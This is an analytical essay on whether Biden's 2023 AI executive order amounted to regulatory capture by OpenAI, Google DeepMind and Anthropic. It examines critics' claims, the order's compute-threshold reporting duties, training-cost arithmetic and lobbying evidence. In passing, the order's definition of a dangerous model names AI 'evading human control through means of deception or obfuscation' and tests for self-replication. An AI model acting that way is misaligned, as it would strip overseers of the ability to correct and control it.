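# The Charge That Biden's AI Executive Order Was Regulatory Capture by Frontier Labs

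## What Ng, LeCun and others alleged in late 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". In the days around the signing, several prominent computer scientists, investors and technology writers accused the leading AI companies of stoking fear of human extinction to win rules that would shut out their competitors. They called this regulatory capture, and some said that Biden's order was the result.

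### Regulatory capture and the order

"Regulatory capture" is a term from economics. In a 2006 review of the research, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó defined it broadly as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The United States had no AI agency to capture in 2023, so the accusation only makes sense under the broad definition. The term also implies that regulation favors the special interest at the public's expense, so a large company's support for a rule that protects the public is not enough to make that rule capture.

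When a company wants regulation, it is usually because the rule hurts its competitors more. George Stigler's 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which founded much of this research, examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Railroads competed with trucks for freight, so they benefited from low limits. A rule can have the same effect even when it applies to every company equally. If compliance costs each company $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $5 billion loses 0.1% of it, while a startup with revenue of $10 million loses half. If the startup leaves the market, the large company may gain more than it spent on compliance. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and they call a company already in the market an incumbent.

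The alleged incumbents were the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2023 these were mainly OpenAI under Sam Altman, Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis and Anthropic under Dario Amodei. They sold access to their best models but kept the trained parameters private. Other developers, including Meta, released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People in the 2023 debate usually called these models "open source". At least some people inside Google saw them as real competition. According to DailyAI, a memo leaked from the company earlier that year described open-source developers doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

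CSET (2023), a policy research center at Georgetown University, counted 36 pages and hundreds of provisions in the order. The provision that drew most of the criticism used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. It would require developers of the most powerful models to notify the government when they trained one and to hand over the results of their safety tests. The order identified those models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations for most of them. Several of the accusers conflated this reporting requirement with licensing, which would have forbidden a company to build or release a model without permission.

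### The accusations

Andrew Ng made his complaint on 25 October, before the order came out. Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team, taught Altman at Stanford and now runs AI Fund, which builds and backs AI startups. He opened the Halloween issue of his newsletter, *Feel the Fear! AI Turns Deadly, Data Disappears, Criminals Clone Voices* (2023), with a letter to readers that also appeared separately as The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. Ng had sought out people who worried about extinction and found their arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He then turned to motives, writing that individuals could earn speaking fees from fear, nonprofits could raise money and legislators could collect campaign contributions. He added that lobbyists for some large companies were trying to persuade policy makers that AI was so dangerous that large models should need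 a government license, and that some of those companies "would prefer not to have to compete with open source". Ng also wrote that he did not doubt the sincerity of many people who shared the worry, though those who repeated his argument tended to leave this out.

The dispute turned to named individuals on Sunday 29 October, in a quarrel on X that DailyAI reproduced. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, had thanked the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission for seeing that the case for existential risk could not be refuted "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that "Altman, Hassabis, and Amodei are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He accused Tegmark, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,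 who shared the Turing Award with him, of "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. If the lobbying worked, he warned, a handful of companies on the US West Coast and in China would control AI and, through it, "people's entire digital diet". Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* also quoted the post's positive case, that everyone needed to be able to contribute to AI systems because they were going to hold all human knowledge and culture.

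The day before Biden signed the order, LeCun was describing an attempt at regulatory capture, and the rule he feared was a ban on open research. He went further in two later posts. On 31 October he remarked, with a smiley, that at least one big technology company was "not lying about AI existential risk", which implies that others were. On 1 November he wrote that regulating products was fine but that he opposed regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". That closely fits the order's computation threshold, though LeCun did not mention the order in that post.

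The charge spread around the world through an interview with Ng in the Australian Financial Review on 30 October, the day Biden signed the order. Ng told the paper's John Davidson, as LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reported, that there were "definitely large tech companies" that did not want open-source rivals and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said this fear had been "a weapon for lobbyists" seeking legislation that would badly damage the open-source community. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), Ng said that two bad ideas, that AI could make humanity extinct and that burdensome licensing was called for, together produced the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of licensing AI. He favored "thoughtful regulation". Elon Musk replied that the danger lay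 in computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage", which is roughly the argument for a high compute threshold.

All of these widely quoted passages concern licensing and legislation, and the order was neither. Ng did not name a company in them, but journalists did. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) said the remarks seemed to attack Hassabis and Altman, and Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, took the target to be OpenAI "and presumably Google". Newton's piece was about the order, so Ng's complaint about licensing reached readers as part of the week's news about Biden. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) opened by saying that Big Tech "is lying about some AI risks to shut down competition", although its headline used "inflating fears" and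 Ng's own phrase in the quoted passages was "creating fear".

Ng criticized the order on 31 October, for reasons that did not depend on lobbyists having influenced its drafting. In a post on X, Ng (2023) objected that the Defense Production Act, normally reserved for war or national emergencies, made the government see AI through "the lens of security". According to Data Science Central's summary, he also argued that AI has civilian and military uses, as electricity and encryption do, that safety in the two should not be conflated, and that a compute threshold is the wrong trigger for reporting.

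Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Windows at Microsoft, called the order "a clear case of regulatory capture" in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, published in Hardcore Software that same week. His best argument is about the burden of dealing with government. By his count, the order gave 29 officials of roughly cabinet rank a part in overseeing AI. He argued that few new companies can manage even the ordinary security and privacy certifications needed to sell software in the United States, and that only the largest could deal with 29 departments or call the White House deputy chief of staff to have the rules adjusted. He compared the order to a hypothetical 1970s government cap on the size of everyone's databases except IBM's, with exemptions only for those who submitted to rules that IBM had helped write and that were too burdensome for a small company.

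Sinofsky had much less evidence about how the order came to be. He asserted that the incumbents had fed their wishes into it through lobbyists and White House contacts, but cited no meeting, document or draft. He wrote of the compute thresholds, "Where did these numbers come from? I have no idea." His "good guess" was that people testifying before Congress had proposed them, choosing numbers that would not disturb their own plans. He complained, fairly, that an executive order leaves no public history of debate from which to trace its sources, but this also means that his charge about who shaped the order rested on a guess. Elsewhere in the essay he blamed "technology doomsayers having won the ear of the White House", which is a different explanation unless the doomsayers and the incumbents were the same people.

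In *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery quoted Sinofsky at length and linked fear of AI to policy through the extinction statement of May 2023. That one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, signed by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Thompson recalled a recent interview in which the policy analyst Gregory Allen said that it was hard to overstate the statement's effect on Washington. If regulation locks in incumbents, Thompson reasoned, it was notable that the early winners in AI were the keenest to raise the alarm, though they were apparently not concerned enough to stop work. He labeled this analysis "ultra-cynical" but still ended by describing the order as swayed by "the most cynical attempts at regulatory capture the tech industry has ever seen".

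Allen's remark is evidence that the statement got Washington's attention, but Thompson did not try to show that this attention led to any particular clause in the order. He also got the central provision wrong. He wrote that developers could exceed the order's limits if they were "registered and approved", but the order required them to report, not to get approval.

A letter to Biden followed within days. Borella (2023), writing for a patent-law site, listed LeCun among its signatories, along with technology executives and venture capitalists, and summarized its argument as a warning that the order would leave AI in the hands of a few wealthy companies. In *Open Source AI*, McNamara (2023), an engineer who says he signed the letter, stressed the order's broad definitions, which he thought would stifle open-source work, and asked for continued talks with the administration. As both describe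 it, the letter addressed the order's effects and made no claim about who was behind the order. McNamara singled out Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among those who submitted it. A month later, Casado told a Senate forum that "AI doomerism" risked producing misguided regulation (Casado 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

Ng and LeCun also both signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures, including those of investors and civil-rights researchers such as Joy Buolamwini. The signatories accused no lab and did not mention the order, so the statement hardly belongs with the capture charge, though it is sometimes grouped with it. They granted that open models carry risks but called it naive "at best" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. They also warned that rushing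 into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

In his letter of 15 November in The Batch's *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI, Actors Reach Accord on AI* (2023), Ng repeated that exaggerated risk gave legislators cover to hamper open source. He also reported that few of the senior US officials he spoke with seemed to find extinction realistic, and that the subject "tends to lead to eye-rolls". They worried about disinformation, and one faction worried about adversaries using open models. If Ng read the officials correctly, fear of extinction was unlikely to sway the people closest to the order, which is hard to reconcile with Allen's account. Ng came closest to a charge against the order in December, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). He said that large companies were hyping fear to obtain licensing "or mandating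 burdensome reporting requirements" that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. The order did impose reporting requirements, and Ng criticized its compute threshold in the same statement, but he did not say that the companies had procured the order.

The accusers had interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away, and Thompson thought it did so because it expected to profit from what other people built with them. Ng and Casado invest in startups. The charge needs better evidence than the labs' motives, because judging by motive alone would also discredit their critics.

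### Three claims in one charge

Taken apart, the charge contains three claims, and each can be true or false without the others:

1. The order protects incumbents.
2. The labs' lobbying produced it.
3. The labs spread fears that they did not hold.

The order's text is the main evidence for whether it protects incumbents, because it shows whom the order covers, what it requires of them and whether a small company could bear the cost. Finding out whether lobbying produced the order takes evidence about drafts, meetings and requests, and about what officials would have done anyway. Sinofsky partly recognized this difference when he wrote that readers who doubted the order was a product of capture should at least accept that it was "enormously beneficial to incumbents". Officials can write a rule that favors large companies by accident, perhaps because large companies are the only ones they know.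 Lobbyists can also work hard for a rule and get one that does them little good.

Capture requires both of these claims to be true, but not the claim about insincerity. The head of a lab could sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and also believe, as people tend to, that their own lab is more careful than its rivals. If they asked for strict licensing and got it, and the rivals closed, the rule would have served their company even though they had been honest. The economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern in 1983 under the name "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists campaigned on principle to close the bars on Sundays, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, welcomed the extra trade. LeCun gave Hinton and Bengio a role like the Baptists' when he told Hinton that the two of them were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to lock up AI research.

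A lab could also lie about extinction without capturing regulators, if the lie influenced nobody. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. That is a good reply to someone who doubts Hinton's sincerity, but it doesn't settle who gained from the order.

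## What the order required and which companies it reached

Most of the order's 36 pages assigned tasks to federal agencies. Section 4.2 imposed duties on companies, so the claim that the order protected incumbents depends mainly on which companies had to comply with that section and what compliance cost them.

### What companies had to report

Section 3(k) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to work in a wide range of contexts and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,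 automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if its developer added safeguards.

The order's example about evading human control is the closest it came to the extinction scenarios that Ng complained about. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani pointed out in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that the order mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor existential risk.

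Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information, under the Defense Production Act, from companies that were developing such models or showed an intent to. They had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against physical and digital attack;
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how they guarded them;
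- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful or unexpected behavior, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, such as self-replication and help with biological weapons. Anyone who acquired or owned a large enough computing cluster also had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

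Section 4.2(b) left the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters the duties covered. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. They also applied to clusters in a single data center with fast networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

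All of these duties are duties to inform. Nothing in section 4.2 lets an official refuse a training run, delay a release or set a passing score on a red-team test. Thompson's phrase "registered and approved" therefore does not fit the order. The Washington Examiner's *Biden’s AI executive order slams small entities* made a similar mistake when it described the thresholds as governing "how much computing power can be used to train models", although it later mentioned reports. A developer of open-weight models could also comply and still publish. It had to tell the government how it protected the weights, but it could truthfully answer that it had put them on the internet.

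### What a run at the threshold cost

Suppose that a company rents H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chips in 2023, and that each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second. A run at the threshold then takes

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million. To finish in 90 days, the company would need about 32,000 chips running continuously.

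These assumptions make the bill somewhat low for 2023. The H100's peak speed, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, is 9.89×10^14 operations per second, so the example assumes that the company gets about 40% of the peak. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B got less, about 3.4×10^14 operations per second per chip, based on the 30.84 million H100-hours Meta reported and the research institute Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8×10^25 operations in total. The hourly price of $2 was also low for a time when H100s were scarce. At $4, the bill is about $280 million.

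An estimate based on GPT-4 is higher still. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1×10^25 operations, and according to a legal commentary on JD Supra, OpenAI indicated that training cost more than $100 million. A run at the threshold needed nearly five times as many operations, so at GPT-4's cost per operation it would have cost almost $500 million. Developers also pay for experiments and abandoned runs, and the final run accounts for less than half of their computing spending, as the title of Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates.

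By 2026 the chips were much faster but also more expensive to rent. Nvidia's B200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25×10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a run at the threshold takes 31 million chip-hours, and at an assumed $4 an hour it costs about $125 million, not much less than the original example. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast, could cut the cost to about $60 million. These numbers are rough because rental prices vary widely with the length of the contract, but an ordinary startup could not afford any of them.

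In 2023 no open-weight model was near the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). Falcon 180B, from a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, had 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10^24 operations, or about one twenty-sixth of the threshold. By the same rule, Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, was at less than one hundredth. The leading closed models were also below the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis, reported a Biden official's remark that the threshold was meant to exclude current models and cover the next generation.

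Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds AI safety work and invested early in Anthropic, defended the order by arguing that it covered only heavily funded companies. That is right for general-purpose models but wrong for biological ones. By the arithmetic above, training a biological model at the limit of 10^23 operations takes 69,000 chip-hours and costs about $140,000, which a startup or a university laboratory can afford. EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, used about 10^24 operations for its protein model ESM3 in 2024, ten times the limit. The order could therefore reach small developers, but these companies were not competing with ChatGPT, and it is hard to see what OpenAI or Google would gain from their paperwork.

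### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department first applied section 4.2 on 26 January 2024, just inside the 90-day deadline, when its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning models of this kind. In September the bureau proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024).

Companies, which could include universities, would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the limit, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The answers would be confidential. A company that later had nothing to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The duty would fall on "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and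 permanent residents, organizations formed under American law, and anyone located in the United States.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The estimate left out biological models, which the bureau planned to cover in a separate survey. The bureau expected respondents to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the work.

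With 15 respondents, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. At $200 an hour, this time costs $67,000, about 0.05% of the $140 million training run. If the bureau had underestimated the work tenfold, the cost would still be only about 0.5% of the run. Neither amount would raise rivals' costs enough to deter a company that can pay for the training run.

Besides the hours of work, companies would have to hand over closely guarded plans, and Morrison Foerster expected some developers to avoid this by building models just under the threshold. Narayanan and colleagues predicted a similar two-tier market, in which the largest developers ignored the threshold and everyone else stayed below it. Such a split is a more plausible way for the rule to have helped incumbents than the cost of compliance. Still, a model trained in 2023 with just under 10^26 operations would have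 used more than four times GPT-4's training compute.

The permanent system never took effect. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. By then, the order's reporting requirement had produced a survey and a proposed rule.

### Competition and open weights

Other parts of the order were meant to help smaller companies. Section 2(b) cited the risk that dominant companies would use their control of chips, computing power, cloud services and data to put competitors at a disadvantage. Section 5.3 directed every agency making AI policy to use its powers to promote competition, and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider new rules. The order also started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data.

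Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, welcomed the research resource in *What's in the AI executive order* but noted that only Congress could fund it properly. The competition provisions were also weak. They did not require the Federal Trade Commission to act, and they offered startup accelerators at most $2 million in prize money, about one seventieth of the cost of a single training run at the threshold. These measures count against the idea that the whole order favored incumbents, but they did little to narrow the gap between incumbents and startups.

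The order asked for a study of models with open weights. Section 4.6 described "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and make recommendations. The study had no compute threshold, so its scope depended on the definition in section 3(k). Llama 2 had enough parameters to meet that definition's size requirement. The open-source advocates who wrote to Biden about broad definitions therefore had reason to worry about what the study would recommend.

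The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that ran the study, received 332 comments, according to its July 2024 *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. The report recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the weights of currently available models. It praised open weights for making AI available to small companies, researchers and nonprofits, and left open the possibility of later restrictions if the evidence called for them. If the labs had hoped the order would lead to limits on open models, the one formal review it set up went against them.

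### Would the rule have tightened?

Ng's best argument was about the order's future effects. In his post of 31 October 2023, he granted that it "isn't currently stifling startups and open source" but thought it a step in that direction. He argued that computing gets cheaper ("Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch"), so a fixed threshold will catch more developers every year, including small companies without the compliance staff of big technology companies. He also argued that reporting requirements tend to grow. Engine similarly wrote that the thresholds "don't come anywhere near directly impacting startups" but feared that reporting would cement the position of the largest companies, because government is slow and usually expands the reach of its rules.

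The order addressed the first problem by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis", and the bureau said in 2024 that updates might limit the number of additional companies affected. Its proposal kept the 10^26 threshold but mostly loosened the one for clusters. Morrison Foerster had calculated that 10^20 operations per second meant about 50,000 H100s, using a peak speed that assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the arithmetic. The bureau proposed measuring capacity without sparsity, which doubles the number to about 100,000. It also proposed raising the networking speed at which a cluster counted, but dropping the condition that the machines sit in one data center, which could have brought more clusters in. This is thin evidence of how officials would have used the power over ten years, and a secretary could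 also have lowered the threshold or neglected to update it.

The fear that reporting requirements would lead to licensing also had some basis in the order's text. Section 4.4 asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help with weapons of mass destruction. Narayanan and colleagues judged the order good for openness on balance, but they too said that the register of large models might lead to licensing.

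A federal license for AI models would almost certainly have needed a new law. As Morrison Foerster explained, an executive order can bind private companies only where the Constitution or Congress has given the president the power. The provision of the Defense Production Act that the Commerce Department relied on is about obtaining information, and even that use of it was disputed. At a U.S. House hearing, a member objected that Congress had not authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies.

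The rescission ended the reporting requirement, so nobody can know what it would have become. Federal policy has since avoided permits. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reported that the 2026 order on voluntary access to frontier models states that it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

### Who has crossed the threshold since

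Ng's prediction about the threshold is easier to test. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data to pass 10^26 operations was Grok-3, released by Elon Musk's xAI in February 2025. Trump had rescinded the order a month earlier, so no model known to be above the threshold came out while the order was in force. But most of Grok-3's training must have taken place before the rescission, and the duty to report planned training runs would have applied to xAI. The first company known to have crossed the threshold was a rival of the three accused labs, founded only in 2023 but rich enough to build one of the largest computing clusters in the world.

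The table sets Epoch AI's estimates, and the calculation for Falcon above, against the threshold.

| Model | Released | Weights at release | Training compute (operations) | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1×10^25 | 21% |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | Open | 3.8×10^24 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | 3.8×10^25 | 38% |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Closed | 4.6×10^26 | 460% |
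| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Closed | 1.5×10^26 (speculative) | 150% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | about 5×10^26 | 500% |

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Developers often publish too little for anyone to estimate their compute, so the real number of models above the threshold is surely higher than public estimates show. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that a rule based on training compute would have to handle many models or raise its threshold over time.

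Ng was right that a fixed threshold would catch more and more models, but the evidence so far gives less support to his explanation. Epoch AI found that training compute at the frontier was growing 4.6-fold a year while spending on the hardware for the largest run was growing about threefold, so most of the growth came from bigger budgets rather than cheaper computing. The developers known to have crossed the threshold by late 2026 are very large companies. Small ones may follow by 2030 if prices fall far enough.

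Open-weight developers seem to have stayed below the threshold for longer. In Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, the largest released open-weight model was Llama 3.1 405B. The position in 2026 is less clear. Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese labs, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that American export controls have left those labs short of computing power. The proposed rule would not have applied to a Chinese company training in China, but an American company that released an open-weight model above the threshold would have had to report. Having to report is a small disadvantage, but it fits a warning by Sinofsky, which Stratechery quoted in 2023, that the order would favor new companies in other countries as well as American incumbents.

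State legislators kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue floor for its safety frameworks and its 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Unlike Biden's order, these laws exempt a startup from those duties if it trains a model above the threshold but has too little revenue.

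## What the labs asked for and how far they shaped the order

The claim that the labs' lobbying produced the order is hard to test, because most lobbying leaves no public trace. The available evidence can show access, meaning that a lab had the chance to make its case to officials; agreement, meaning that the order contained something a lab had wanted; or cause, meaning that a provision would have been missing or different without the lab's efforts. Showing capture requires evidence of cause, but in 2023 the accusers mostly had evidence of access and agreement.

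### Altman's request for licenses

Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). When Senator Peter Welch compared this to licensing a nuclear reactor, Altman called it "a great analogy". Ng was therefore right that at least one leading company was asking for licenses.

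Altman also said several times that the rules should spare small developers. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define what it covered, Altman said the easiest threshold would be an amount of computing power, which could move up or down over time. He said he would prefer to define dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Startups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would come under a different framework. He told Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google", and warned against burdens that a company like his could handle and a smaller one could not. He did not ask for a full exemption, because "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model".

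This answers the complaint about startups better than the complaint about open models. Under Altman's proposal, a company that wanted to release the weights of a very capable model, most obviously Meta, would have needed a license. A regulator might well have refused one, since nobody can recall weights after publication. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman said it was dangerous but also had a benefit, because the government would have fewer companies to watch. LeCun could fairly have quoted that answer to support the charge of regulatory capture.

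The other two witnesses' testimony does not fit an account of incumbents against everyone else. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, also wanted licenses, modeled on drug approval. Right after Altman's answer to Welch, Marcus warned that regulatory capture was another danger, in which "we just keep out the little players". Christina Montgomery of IBM, a much older incumbent than OpenAI, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

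The accused labs also disagreed with each other. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", according to Bordelon's Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

The order contained no licensing requirement, but this is weak evidence that the White House turned Altman down, since a president could hardly have created one without Congress. Altman had made his request to Congress, where Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework that never became law. But SiliconANGLE (2023) also quoted Altman as proposing "licensing or registration requirements". The order's requirement to report large training runs resembles registration, so it matched the milder part of OpenAI's request.

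### The "Frontier AI Regulation" paper

In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published a more detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*. Nine of its 24 authors had ties to AI developers. Four listed OpenAI as their employer, and a fifth had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Two were at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at the research arm of Cohere, a smaller developer. Most of the others worked at universities and think tanks, and two were at Akin Gump, a law and lobbying firm. A note on the first page says the authors did not necessarily endorse every claim and did not speak for their employers.

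Anderljung and colleagues wanted three things from government:

- a process for setting safety standards;
- registration and reporting, so that regulators could see what developers were doing;
- ways to make developers comply, for which they considered giving an agency enforcement powers or licensing the deployment, and perhaps the development, of frontier models.

They warned that such a regime could overregulate and stifle innovation. They suggested "some very large amount of computational resources" as an initial criterion for which models to regulate, and said the definition should later take account of other features.

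The order took up the standard-setting and the reporting, but not the means of making developers comply with safety standards.

The order's wording also closely matches that of the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing personalized disinformation, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes all of these except disinformation, and describes the last as evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Two groups of writers are unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently within four months. The drafters had probably read the paper, or a text that both groups had used.

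This is the best evidence that lab employees affected the order's text and did not just agree with it. But they seem to have contributed a description of a dangerous model, and that description by itself restricted nobody.

### Where 10^26 came from

The origin of the threshold is undocumented. Anderljung and colleagues gave no number in the passage where they suggested a compute filter, and Altman gave none when he described one to Ossoff.

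Officials said at a White House briefing that the threshold would miss current models and catch the next generation, according to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who attended. Scharre described the briefing to Henshall, who wrote *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023) for Time. That aim nearly determines the threshold of 10^26 operations, which is the next power of ten above Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, about 2×10^25. Henshall also cited Epoch AI's finding that training compute was doubling every six months. At that rate a fivefold increase takes about 14 months, so the next generation would have crossed the threshold fairly soon. An official could have worked this out without a lab's help.

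Sinofsky was partly right when he guessed that congressional witnesses had picked numbers to spare their own plans. Many of the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in July 2023 exempted everything already on the market, because they applied only to models more powerful than any yet released. The document listed GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the released models. But the exemption also covered the open models of 2023, and a threshold meant to catch the next generation would have applied to the labs' own planned models first.

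Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI when Biden signed the order, would be the natural person to settle the matter. In a reply to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he defended how he came to work at the White House but did not address the threshold.

### Meetings, promises and a leaked draft

The labs had access to the White House, where Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in May 2023. Meta was not at the meeting, which gives LeCun's complaint some support.

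Meta did take part in the voluntary commitments, along with those four companies, Amazon and the startup Inflection. The seven promised, among other things, to have their models tested internally and externally before release and to protect unreleased model weights. Three months later, the order required developers above the threshold to report their test results and how they protected their weights. The companies had already agreed to do the work they would have to report on, so the order added little work for them. The commitments are also a plausible route to influence, because a company that helps write a promise also helps write a rule based on it. But the White House wanted the promises too, and no public evidence shows which side proposed which one.

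In a similar case, Matsakis (2023), in *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*, reported for Semafor on a draft of the order leaked in September. The draft would have made cloud companies tell the government when a customer bought a large amount of computing power. OpenAI, Microsoft and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had all proposed something like it. Matsakis took this as a sign that Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, were having "a big impact in Washington". The evidence shows that the draft agreed with these proposals, and the interests involved are mixed. Microsoft would have had to do some of the reporting. Matsakis pointed out that it would also have had to report any promising startup that rented its machines to compete with OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major investor. The final order asked for rules on foreign customers only, which removed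 most of that worry for American startups.

### RAND, Open Philanthropy and the fellows

The strongest evidence that outsiders caused parts of the order concerns RAND. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had shaped parts of it. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), an interview with Bordelon about the story, reports that some of them had moved to RAND from the Biden administration the year before. The opinion site Liberty Nation quoted an AI researcher who told Politico that RAND had been the "initial recommender for key provisions" and had therefore gone beyond technical help into an "influence operation". RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that RAND researches critical topics and then shares its findings, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

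If the researcher was right, then RAND's recommendations did cause some of the order's provisions. To turn this into capture by the labs, one also has to show that RAND was working for them, and here the evidence consists of money and personal ties. RAND received more than $15 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, to study risks from AI and biology. Bordelon listed the foundation's links to the labs:

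- It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021.
- One of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.
- RAND's own chief executive, Jason Matheny, joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic in September 2023, the month before Biden signed the order.

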